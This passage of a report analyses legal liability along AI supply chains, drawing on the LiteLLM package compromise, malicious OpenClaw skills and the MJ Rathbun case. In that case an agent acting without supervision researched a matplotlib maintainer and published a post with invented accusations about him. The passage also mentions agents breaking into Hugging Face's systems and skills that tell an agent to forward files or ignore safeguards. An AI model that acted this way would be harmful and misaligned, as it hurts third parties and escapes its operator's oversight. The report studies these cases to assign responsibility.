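In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue that it autonomously caused the harm. This rule comes from AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Baker Botts and is section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It has no exception for people who work for free, so it applies to a volunteer fine-tuner as well as to a company.

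AB 316's practical effect may be small. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's senators, found no case in which the barred defence had succeeded. Ramakrishnan found no case over a model's dangerous behaviour in which the developer had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have argued that they took reasonable precautions, an argument the law doesn't affect. OpenAI, for example, pointed to its safety tests in *Raine v. OpenAI*, another suit over a teenager's suicide.

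Business groups worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system worked. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to make clear that defendants can still argue that others were at fault. The law also lets defendants present evidence about causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm.

AB 316 therefore does little to settle disputes between contributors. The health-coaching company couldn't argue in a California court that its app gave the advice autonomously, but it could still blame the volunteer for weakening the model's refusals. The volunteer could blame the company for switching off the filter, and the model developer could blame both. The customer would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

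### Whether product liability covers a free release

Even if a model is a product, US product liability applies only to those who sell it or distribute it commercially, which can include giving it away. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, includes businesses that provide products to promote some other commercial activity. Ramakrishnan thinks this arguably covers a company that releases weights for commercial advantage, such as increasing demand for its other products. If the developer has no such motive, product liability almost certainly doesn't apply. Negligence can apply in either case, unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds.

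Courts could extend product liability to non-commercial releases, but Ramakrishnan warns that this could make hobbyists liable for defects they didn't create, because product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution. Suppose a developer releases a model without a commercial motive, and the model gives dangerous information to users who are clearly suicidal. A hobbyist then builds it into a free public app. If the developer's release counted as distribution, the hobbyist's would too, and both could be liable for the same defect.

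Ramakrishnan finds liability plausible for the developer but much less plausible for the hobbyist. In one California case, the court gave three reasons for holding a distributor strictly liable: the distributor may be able to make the product safer, it may be the only business the victim can reach, and it can spread the cost of compensation. At most, the second reason applies to the hobbyist. Courts could exempt hobbyists, but each exception would make the law less predictable.

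This argument is weaker when the hobbyist helped create the danger, for example by adding harmful instructions or removing a filter. Courts can hold such a person liable for negligence without imposing strict liability for every free app.

Product liability also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. In the incident that prompted the European Parliament's debate, 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would be a better basis for a claim than product liability, because OpenAI hadn't sold or distributed the unreleased model. Such a case would offer little guidance on dividing responsibility along a chain, since one company controlled both the model and the test.

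### Negligence or strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability on the ground that causation is hard to prove. Even if a developer negligently skipped some tests, a victim may be unable to show that those tests would have prevented her injury. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, another law professor, Paul Ohm, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

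Like Anat Lior, Ramakrishnan thinks courts can judge carelessness without understanding a model's inner workings. They can examine a company's tests, release decisions and accident record, and can require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Much of product liability is close to negligence anyway, because a jury often has to weigh a design's risks and benefits.

Another argument against general strict liability is that it might lead a developer to withhold a model that is good for society overall. A useful model, especially a free one, may help many people who pay the developer nothing, so the developer would pay for the harm but receive only part of the benefit. A court applying a negligence standard can take the wider benefits into account.

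Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability could give developers worse incentives when they decide how to release a model. A hosted service can log who used it and for what. If an attacker uses downloaded weights, the victim may never prove which model was involved. That gives a self-interested developer a reason to publish the weights even when doing so is riskier. Under negligence, a jury could treat the decision to publish as careless, but under strict liability it wouldn't consider whether the developer had a good reason for its decision.

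The argument is weaker if the victim can't identify the model at all, because her negligence claim would then fail too. A negligence claim has a better chance only if there is some evidence of causation and the court is lenient about the rest. This problem doesn't arise in the health-coaching case, because the company knows which weights it ran.

Ramakrishnan proposes changing negligence law to help victims. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. That would remove much of the advantage of strict liability. It could also expose a volunteer to a trial over a model that someone else had put to dangerous use, unless courts separated the model's behaviour from what later contributors had added.

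Neither system gives developers a good reason to look for risks, because internal test results can help a victim prove causation, and evidence that a company ignored a known danger can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers investigate risks properly, and does not claim that negligence law can do this alone.

### The AI LEAD Act

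The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide and let victims sue in federal court, including for financial and reputational harm. A developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, or a broken promise about the product. It would also be liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken all possible care.

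The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. Unlike the EU's product liability directive, it has no exemption for non-commercial open-source software. Since the bill treats fine-tuning as part of design, the volunteer in the health-coaching case would probably count as a developer. The framework's maintainers might too, because the definition of an AI system includes software that helps make decisions or carry out actions.

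A deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates an AI system, would take on a developer's liability if it caused harm by substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. A modification is substantial if it alters the system's purpose, function or design and the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. A developer would escape strict liability only for harm that such a modification "solely caused".

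These definitions suit a finished product better than open weights. As under the EU directive, a court would have to decide whether a general licence to modify a model authorises every fine-tune. If it does, even a dangerous fine-tune would not be a substantial modification. Parties would also dispute the word "solely" when the harm depends on several contributions, as in the invented replays.

Integrators would face another risk, because a deployer may be liable in a developer's place if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. A company that builds on weights from an untraceable volunteer could therefore have to pay for a defect in them. It could seek the money back, but that right is worth little if nobody can find the volunteer. Foreign developers would have to appoint a representative in the United States, which might help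 victims sue large companies but would be hard to enforce against people who upload models anonymously.

The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability for harm from an AI system. This could affect the disclaimers in the MIT and Apache licences. Maintainers would have a good argument that refusing liability for free software is reasonable, but this isn't written into the bill.

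The act would let states keep stronger protections. It would apply to any suit that began after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier. It had not moved beyond introduction in the Senate by the end of August 2026, according to PolicyRisk.

### Other federal proposals and their status

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead give developers immunity when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, PYMNTS reports, provided that the developers publish a model card and key design specifications. The reasoning is that a professional can use this information to judge the tool. The Act wouldn't protect the developer in the health-coaching case, where no professional stood between the app and the customer.

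In 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act (Manatt, *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, 2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes what appears to be the same proposal, which repeats the AI LEAD Act's treatment of deployers who modify a system and adds a duty of care for chatbots.

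Later proposals responded to AI agents' break-ins at outside organisations. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had explained before introducing it that he intended AI firms to answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. That division is clearer for a company's finished agent than for one its operator assembled from free parts, because the operator has also done some of the design.

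Other Republicans at the September hearing were more concerned about falling behind China. In October, Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft bill would create a federal duty of care for AI firms but override state AI laws, possibly including AB 316. Its effect on ordinary negligence claims would depend on how broadly Congress defined a state AI law.

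As of early December 2026, there was no report that any of these proposals had become law. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing new legislation on AI companies' liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

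### The health-coaching case under US law

Suppose the company sold its app in a state whose courts follow the reasoning in *Garcia*, and no new federal law applies.

| Contributor | Likely position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small company | Liable | Sold a health app with its safety filter off and a harmful instruction in the persona file |
| Volunteer fine-tuner | Possibly liable for negligence | Weakened the model's refusals, but may not have foreseen the danger |
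| Framework maintainers | Not liable | Nothing was wrong with the framework |
| Persona author | Uncertain | Wrote the harmful instruction, but as text for an unknown use |
| Model developer | Probably not liable | Took no part in building the app, and others changed the model |

The customer has a strong claim against the company in both negligence and product liability. The company could foresee questions about medicines, and the filter prevented nearly all the harmful answers in the replays, which is good evidence that a safer design was feasible. Leaving out the filter was a design choice, so the product claim fits the ruling in *Garcia*. The negligence claim doesn't depend on whether the app is a product, although the company could still raise a free-speech defence.

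A jury might also award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the plaintiff's actual loss, if it decided that the company had been recklessly indifferent to a known danger. She would be less likely to receive them if the company had only failed to think about the risk.

Product liability probably doesn't apply to the volunteer, because the volunteer gave the fine-tune away without a business motive. A negligence claim would depend on what the volunteer knew, tested and told others. If the volunteer had recommended the model for health advice despite knowing that it refused fewer dangerous requests, the claim would be fairly strong. If the only mistake was failing to publish a warning, causation would be hard to prove, because a company that switched off its own filter and told its assistant never to refer users to a doctor might well have ignored the warning.

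The customer could try to sue the model developer as the maker of a component. She could argue that the model was defective as released, because in the replays the original weights occasionally produced the dangerous advice even without the harmful instruction. The developer would reply that it had published a general model that needed further safeguards before anyone used it for health advice, and that someone else had produced the version in the app. This defence would be weaker if the developer had promoted the model for unsupervised medical use, or had known how easily fine-tuning removed its refusals but given no warning.

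Pre-trial discovery would help her test these arguments. American courts can order the company to hand over its logs and tests, and can usually order people outside the case to produce documents too. If she could identify the volunteer, she might obtain the fine-tune's training records without suing its maker.

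## Maintainers of free middleware

The framework's maintainers aren't liable in the health-coaching case because nothing was wrong with their framework. When middleware does fail, maintainers have several partial protections. An "as is" clause can defeat claims by people who took the code, EU product liability law excludes free software supplied outside a business, and Article 25 of the AI Act exempts suppliers of free tools from its written-agreement requirement. None of these rules out a negligence claim by a third party. The standard of reasonable care for an unpaid maintainer depends largely on how the harm came about.

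### Defaults, known flaws, hijacked releases and add-ons

Maintainers choose their software's defaults, and many users never change them. Gemini CLI's "fail-open" design is an example of a harmful default. The health-coaching company, by contrast, switched off its safety filter itself. If the framework had shipped with the filter off and the documentation hadn't mentioned it, the customer would have had an argument against the maintainers too.

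Once maintainers know of a flaw, the main issue is what they do about it. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an older summary of US law, people who give or lend an object can be liable if they knew it was dangerous and didn't warn the recipient. It is unsettled whether courts would apply this rule to free code, but it suggests a sensible minimum, which is to warn users. A repair may take a volunteer weeks, but posting a warning, or a notice that nobody maintains the project any more, takes minutes. Under the gross negligence standard that Choi proposes, a volunteer who concealed a serious flaw would probably be liable, but one who was merely slow to fix it would probably not.

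A compromised release is a malicious version that an attacker publishes under the project's name. The maintainers are victims as well, so a claim against them would depend on how well they protected their accounts and build systems.

The obvious person to blame for a harmful add-on is the stranger who made it, but that person is often anonymous. The maintainers' part is limited to how they run the registry that lists it and what their software lets it do.

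### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a free gateway that lets a program send requests to more than 100 language models through one interface. Its maker, the start-up BerriAI, also offers a hosted version. TechInformed reports that programmers download the package nearly 95 million times a month. Many of them never chose it, because other software, including some agent frameworks, installs it automatically.

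The attack apparently began with Trivy, another free tool, which scans software for security flaws. Attackers had already compromised Trivy when LiteLLM's automated build process used it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the maintainers believe this was how the attackers reached their publishing system.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install packages. They bypassed the project's normal release process and left the source code on GitHub unchanged, so anyone who inspected that code would have found nothing wrong. The malicious code appears to have searched each computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also included a type of file that Python can run whenever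 it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

Users' exposure depended on how they had installed LiteLLM. The official Docker image (a ready-made bundle of the gateway and the software it needs) specifies an exact version of each dependency, so its users were unaffected. Anyone whose installer fetched the newest version during the attack could get a malicious one, whether they ran the installer themselves or other software ran it for them.

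BerriAI could therefore argue that affected companies should have "pinned" their software, meaning kept it to a specific version. Pinning is a common and easy precaution, but it also delays security fixes, so a company that installs the latest version isn't obviously careless.

LiteLLM's maintainers replaced their credentials, hired Google's security firm Mandiant and stopped publishing releases. They resumed on 30 March with version 1.83.0, which they built on a new system with stricter separation between its parts. They also checked earlier releases, back to version 1.78.0, against the source code and reported no sign of tampering.

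### The breach at Mercor and the contractors' lawsuits

The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, was the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being affected by the attack. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and a user database. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected companies, but its spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about the hackers' claim, according to Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

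Contractors whose personal details Mercor held soon sued the company. *Mercor hit with 5 contractor lawsuits in a week over data breach* (Newsham and Rollet, 2026) describes suits in federal courts in California and Texas. By 23 April there were at least seven suits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*.

Three of the California suits name only Mercor. In one, Lisa Gill alleges that the company didn't require multi-factor authentication, encrypt sensitive data or limit who could see it. She proposes to represent more than 40,000 people. HR Dive reports that the California claims include negligence, breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment.

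*White and Beltran v. Mercor*, in the Northern District of Texas, names defendants further up the supply chain, including BerriAI, which the complaint calls Berrie AI Incorporated, and Delve, which sells automated compliance services. In an amended complaint filed on 5 April, which the trade website ComplianceHub describes in detail, Heidi White and Kristen Beltran allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports for its customers, and that LiteLLM advertised security certifications it had obtained through Delve. Delve had denied similar accusations in March, according to Newsham and Rollet. No court has tested these allegations.

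The certifications matter because they could count as promises. A company that advertises an independent security audit invites others to rely on it. A volunteer who uploads code "as is" and says nothing about its safety wouldn't face this part of the claim. BerriAI could reply that Delve had deceived it too. The contractors would also have to show that the certifications influenced Mercor's decision to use LiteLLM.

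Because the claimants had no dealings with BerriAI, they must also persuade a court that it owed them a duty of care. They must prove that better protection of BerriAI's publishing system would have prevented the theft, although criminals carried it out and weaknesses at Mercor may have made it worse. If Gill's allegations are true, much of the loss might be Mercor's fault.

The contractors' suits may never produce a ruling on these questions. Large data-breach cases often settle, and Newsham and Rollet cite a survey in which the biggest settlements between 2018 and 2021 mostly paid $1 to $5 per person. The suits could also go to arbitration, which ClaimsHero, a company that recruits claimants, says Mercor's agreement with its workers requires. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that in June Mercor asked a Texas judge to send a separate suit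 over workers' employment status to arbitration. BerriAI didn't sign the workers' agreement, so it might not be able to rely on the arbitration clause. Reports up to June 2026 mention no decision on whether BerriAI is liable.

The breach was a security failure. No assistant gave bad advice or took a harmful action, and the same attack would have worked on a charting package. The lawsuits show that victims may pursue the maker of a free component, at least when a company is behind it. Even a win for the contractors would be weak support for a claim that a gateway's settings had made an assistant dangerous.

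The evidence would also be different. An expert can identify the lines an attacker added to a malicious package by comparing it with the project's source code, but would need replays to estimate the effect of a default setting.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, sets security duties for software and connected devices supplied on the EU market. It places the main duties on manufacturers and lighter ones on "open-source software stewards", a new category for organisations that support free software without selling it.

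| Role | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer: supplies a product commercially under its own name | Assess security risks, use secure default settings, release the product without known exploitable flaws, provide security updates, and report attacks | 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Open-source software steward: an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use | Adopt a security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report certain flaws and incidents | None |
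| Individual contributor with no commercial activity | None | None |

Only an organisation can be a steward, so a volunteer who maintains a package alone isn't one, however many companies use it. OpenClaw's foundation appears to fit the definition, since it is a non-profit with a full-time team supporting software that businesses can use. BerriAI looks more like a manufacturer because it also runs a business based on LiteLLM. Under the Act's recitals, company sponsorship alone doesn't make a free project commercial.

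Manufacturers must also take due care that third-party components don't compromise the security of the finished product. This duty expressly covers free components from non-commercial projects. The recitals suggest checking whether a component receives regular security updates and whether public databases list known vulnerabilities in it. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the maintainers, share any fix it has written, and deal with the flaw in its own product.

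The volunteer can therefore stop maintaining a project without breaching the Act, while a company that sells a product containing the project's code has to notice and respond. This divides responsibility better than a licence disclaimer, which only establishes who is not responsible. But it requires companies to change their habits. In a 2025 survey by Linux Foundation Research, *Unaware and Uncertain*, 46% of manufacturers said they relied passively on open-source projects for security fixes.

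The Act's duties begin in stages.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act is in force, but its main duties don't yet apply |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including checks on components and the article on stewards |

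A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The LiteLLM attack happened before this duty began. Even if the full Act had applied, it might not have required Mercor to check LiteLLM, because the Act covers products supplied to others and leaves many purely online services to different rules.

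The Act covers cybersecurity, which limits its usefulness for assistants. Its requirement of secure defaults could apply to a framework that exposes an agent to the whole internet when installed, but wouldn't obviously apply to one that leaves medical advice unfiltered. The Act also doesn't compensate anyone, although a manufacturer's breach of its security rules could help an injured person establish a defect under the new product liability directive.

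### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry

A skill can be little more than a page of instructions, so writing a harmful one takes little technical knowledge. The firm Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early 2026, found the 341 malicious ones that Li mentions, and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. Many were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, with instructions for the user to install a "prerequisite" first. On Apple computers, the prerequisite was a program that steals passwords.

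The person who wrote such a skill acted deliberately and has no plausible defence, but may be impossible to find, so a victim might turn to the registry. Its operators could argue that a free registry can't examine every upload by hand, and that the user chose to install the skill. But they can remove skills for everyone at once and can see patterns across uploads that no single user could. Before the first reports of an attack, they could also say that they hadn't anticipated this particular trick, but continuing to list the same skills afterwards would resemble leaving a known flaw unfixed.

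OpenClaw's maintainers responded in February 2026 by requiring skill publishers to have a GitHub account at least a week old, letting users report suspicious skills, and hiding any skill that more than three people had reported. They also arranged for VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, to scan every skill. ClawHub blocks skills that the scan identifies as malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones, and rescans active skills daily.

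The maintainers acknowledged that scanning would not catch everything. A virus scanner looks for harmful code, but a skill can also cause harm through ordinary sentences that tell the agent to forward a file or ignore a safeguard. Requiring accounts to be a week old would also do little to stop a patient attacker. Still, a careful registry with few staff would be expected to take these measures, and they would help OpenClaw answer a negligence claim over a skill that got through, though they might not help if the skill predated them.

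### OpenClaw's division of duties

In early 2026, OpenClaw's security documentation gave the person running the agent most of the responsibility for using it safely. The maintainers designed OpenClaw as a personal assistant with one trusted operator per installation, and they did not promise to protect users of a shared installation from one another.

| Matter | What the project does | What it leaves to the operator |
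|---|---|---|
| Strangers' messages | Requires the operator's approval by default before a new sender can talk to the agent | Deciding whom to approve |
| Access from the internet | Provides authentication and a command that checks for risky settings | Keeping the installation off the public internet |
| Plugins and skills | Scans skills on ClawHub | Installing only those they trust |
| Prompt injection | Treats it as a vulnerability if it gets past a security boundary | Limiting the agent's tools and using a sandbox, which restricts what it can reach on the computer |

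Much of this is reasonable. Only the operator knows which accounts the agent can open and what is on the computer, and a maintainer can't stop someone from approving a dishonest contact. The documentation also states plainly that no setup is perfectly secure. If an operator ignored the documentation and exposed an agent to the internet, that would be good evidence against the operator.

The division is hardest to defend for prompt injection. In the HarnessRisk experiments, attacks succeeded more often in OpenClaw than in Nanobot with all four models, which suggests that the danger depends partly on the framework's design, not only on operators' choices. Like a licence disclaimer, a published policy can't settle what the maintainers owe to an outsider, such as a neighbour whose private messages the agent leaks. A court would be more interested in whether the maintainers could reasonably have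 chosen a safer default.

### How developers see their own responsibility

Before agents like OpenClaw existed, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*. Responsible AI guidelines call for engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm, but many of those interviewed didn't think they had the power or ability to do this, or that it was their job. They often saw it as a task for whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

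Widder and Nafus attribute this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can develop and reuse separately. The developer of a good module doesn't need to know where it will be used, and so can easily treat that use as someone else's concern. Widder and Nafus argue that a checklist fails when it assumes an engineer can see and control the whole system. They would rather people start with their existing relationships, such as those with the next developer in the chain.

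The study is small and qualitative, so it can't show how common these attitudes are, and it predates the recent attacks on agent software. The 2025 Linux Foundation survey is newer but narrower, covering whether people in open source know about the Cyber Resilience Act. About 62% of respondents knew little or nothing about it. Neither study shows whether the maintainers of today's agent frameworks feel more responsible than the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed.

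Their advice translates into modest duties for a volunteer. The maintainer of a gateway can't find out what every assistant built on it tells its users, but can document a risky default, answer a security report and protect the account that publishes new versions. These steps are within the maintainer's reach, and a court assessing reasonable care would probably start with them.

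## Persona authors and people who run agents

Maintainers can make an agent's defaults safer, but its operator decides what it may do and how closely anyone watches it. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator had let it run with almost no supervision and has never disclosed their own name.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

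The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, described the affair in four blog posts, all titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Its volunteers were struggling with a surge of poor AI-generated code, so they had required every contribution to have a human who understood it.

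On Tuesday 10 February Shambaugh applied that rule and closed MJ Rathbun's request to change the library. He had also reserved the task for beginners and spent longer writing it up than the fix would have taken.

Within hours, the agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog and linked to it in the matplotlib discussion. The agent had reviewed Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. According to his first account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the post accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

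About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then ran an article about the affair with quotations Shambaugh had never written, which a reporter had used AI to produce. Ars admitted the error and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh points out that readers knew whom to hold responsible for the false quotations, but nobody knew who was running MJ Rathbun.

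### The operator's account and the SOUL.md file

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, so it couldn't leak the operator's data. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. These precautions protected the operator but not the people the agent dealt with.

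The agent's instructions were to find bugs, submit fixes, answer comments, blog often, and schedule all this work itself. The operator typically sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the criticism, the operator only told it to act more professionally. (One sentence of the operator's statement literally says the operator did tell the agent what to say, but the context suggests a missing "not".) The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

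The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, which calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and lists "core truths", including "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Its only real rule is not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." It doesn't mention attacking people, and it doesn't resemble the elaborate prompts people use to defeat a model's safeguards.

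It isn't clear who wrote all of this. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. Some of the spelling mistakes look human, but other lines read as if a model wrote them. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up ideas there.

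Shambaugh gave his own odds on how the post came about.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's estimate |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published it without the operator's instruction or approval | 75% |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% |
| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot for it, and posed as an agent | 5% |

His main evidence is the agent's GitHub record, which shows activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that period, and the agent researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could by hand. But the record can't show whether someone sent the agent a message just before the attack. In a later interview with the Casualty Actuarial Society, Shambaugh accepted that someone could have steered the agent part of the time. The programmer Simon Willison thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this alone, but that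 prompting one to do it would also be "trivial" (Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

Whether the operator ordered the post would matter to a court. An operator who ordered it is in much the same position as someone who wrote it, whereas one who merely failed to watch the agent may be liable only for carelessness. Shambaugh thinks the distinction hardly matters, because personal attacks have become easy to produce either way.

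### What each contributor could have foreseen and prevented

| Contributor | What they could have foreseen | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | That an agent with orders to blog, argue and not ask might publish falsehoods about someone | Read posts before publication, or taken this one down |
| OpenClaw's maintainers | That an agent able to rewrite its own persona might drift | Made such changes depend on the operator's approval |
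| Model companies | Little about this agent, since each saw only part of its work | Trained their models to refuse to write personal attacks |
| GitHub | Nothing specific before the post appeared | Removed the post after a complaint |

In American law, Shambaugh's natural claim against the operator would be defamation. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* treats a statement as published if someone communicates it to a third person intentionally or "by a negligent act". That arguably describes an operator who gives an agent a public blog, tells it to write often and doesn't read the results. The *Restatement* also covers people who unreasonably leave up defamatory material they know is on their property. A blog is a close equivalent of the walls and noticeboards in use when the rule was written. The operator learned of the post when the agent reported the criticism, then kept the agent running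 for days, which is harder to excuse than not having read the post beforehand.

Shambaugh would still have to base the claim on the invented facts, because calling someone insecure or prejudiced is largely opinion, which American law protects. If a court considered him a public figure, he would also have to prove that the operator knew the statements were false or was reckless about their truth.

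In California, AB 316 would stop the operator from arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously. A comment posted from the agent's account made a related but mistaken argument, that an operator can do little to correct an agent except add a line to its prompt. An operator can also revoke the agent's passwords, make it wait for approval or switch it off. An operator can check everything the agent writes before anyone else sees it, which an employer can rarely do with an employee.

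The reasonable level of supervision should depend on what the agent can do to other people. An agent that sorts its owner's photos needs little, while one that can publish, send messages or change other people's records should need approval for at least the acts it can't undo. This needn't mean the constant approvals that operators may say defeat the purpose of an agent. MJ Rathbun, for example, could have fixed bugs without asking and waited for permission only before publishing a post about a named person.

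The case against OpenClaw's maintainers is weaker. Their default file made drift possible, but people had installed the software on hundreds of thousands of computers, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind. An operator or maintainer who ignored the same risk today would find it much harder to call the result unforeseeable.

Anyone bringing a case against a model company would first have to find out whose model wrote the post, and the published accounts don't identify it. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked for it on their websites, but an agent may put the request differently, as one step in a longer job. Nobody can rerun the episode without knowing which model was used, so the operator's habit of switching models made the cause harder to trace as well as the problem harder to notice.

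### A victim without a defendant

Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that finding the computer it runs on is impossible in practice. OpenClaw requires no registration, and Moltbook required only an unverified account on X. The AI Incident Database still lists the deployer as unknown.

Tracing the operator may have been possible in this case. GitHub had records of the agent's account, and any company that supplied a hosted model may have had the operator's payment details. An American claimant can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order such companies to identify the person. But courts also protect anonymous speech. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's highest court required a claimant to produce substantial evidence of defamation before the speaker could be identified. Few victims would pay for such a lawsuit over a blog post,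 and an operator who ran downloaded weights at home and used throwaway accounts would leave fewer records.

It would be hard to hold the remaining contributors responsible in the operator's place. GitHub only hosted the post, so Section 230's immunity for users' content would probably protect the company. The maintainers may not have been careless, and nobody knows which model was involved.

Shambaugh didn't try to unmask the operator. He had offered anonymity in return for information, and he withheld the clues he found because he didn't want a witch hunt. But he wants new rules that make operators liable, tie each agent to its owner, and require platforms to enforce this. Doing this through a public register would expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A platform could instead keep an operator's verified contact details private and release them only under a court order.

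### Whether a persona file is software or information

One operator used MJ Rathbun's persona file, but many authors write persona files for strangers to use. The EU's new product liability directive excludes information, and it is unsettled whether such a file counts as information or as a component of a product.

Persona authors could rely on *Krone*, a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021 under the old directive. A newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader was injured. The court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An American appeals court reached a similar result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), after people fell seriously ill from mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia.

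The readers in those cases saw the text and decided what to do, but the user of an assistant usually never sees its persona file. A program loads the file, which affects every answer much as a setting does. The directive draws a similar line between source code and software, so the same text can be information on a web page and become part of a product once someone runs it. No court has decided whether a persona file changes status in the same way when an integrator builds it into an app, but it could. If it didn't, a company could keep a dangerous instruction outside product law by writing it in English instead of code.

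This dispute makes little difference in the health-coaching case. The company is liable for the whole app, and the persona's author is probably outside the directive anyway because they weren't running a business. The dispute matters mainly for people who sell personas.

Negligence liability depends instead on what the author could foresee. Someone who writes a sinister doctor for a horror story can't be expected to foresee that a company will use the character to advise patients. But if the author in the health-coaching case published the file as a "health coach", the instruction never to refer users to a doctor was obviously dangerous, whichever model ran it. The author might still dispute causation, since the same text can have very different effects on different models. A sensible author would say what a persona is for and point out any line that removes a safeguard.

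### The Eliza case

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man in his thirties who had spent six weeks talking to a character called Eliza on the app Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow believed he would still be alive without those conversations.

The assistant had several layers. The research collective EleutherAI had released the base model, GPT-J, as open source in 2021. Chai Research, the start-up behind the app, had trained it further and ran the service. Eliza was the app's default character, but users could write their own, and several had named theirs Eliza. The press reports don't establish how much the persona text contributed. Lu and colleagues later found that models can also drift into dangerous answers in emotional conversations without any added persona.

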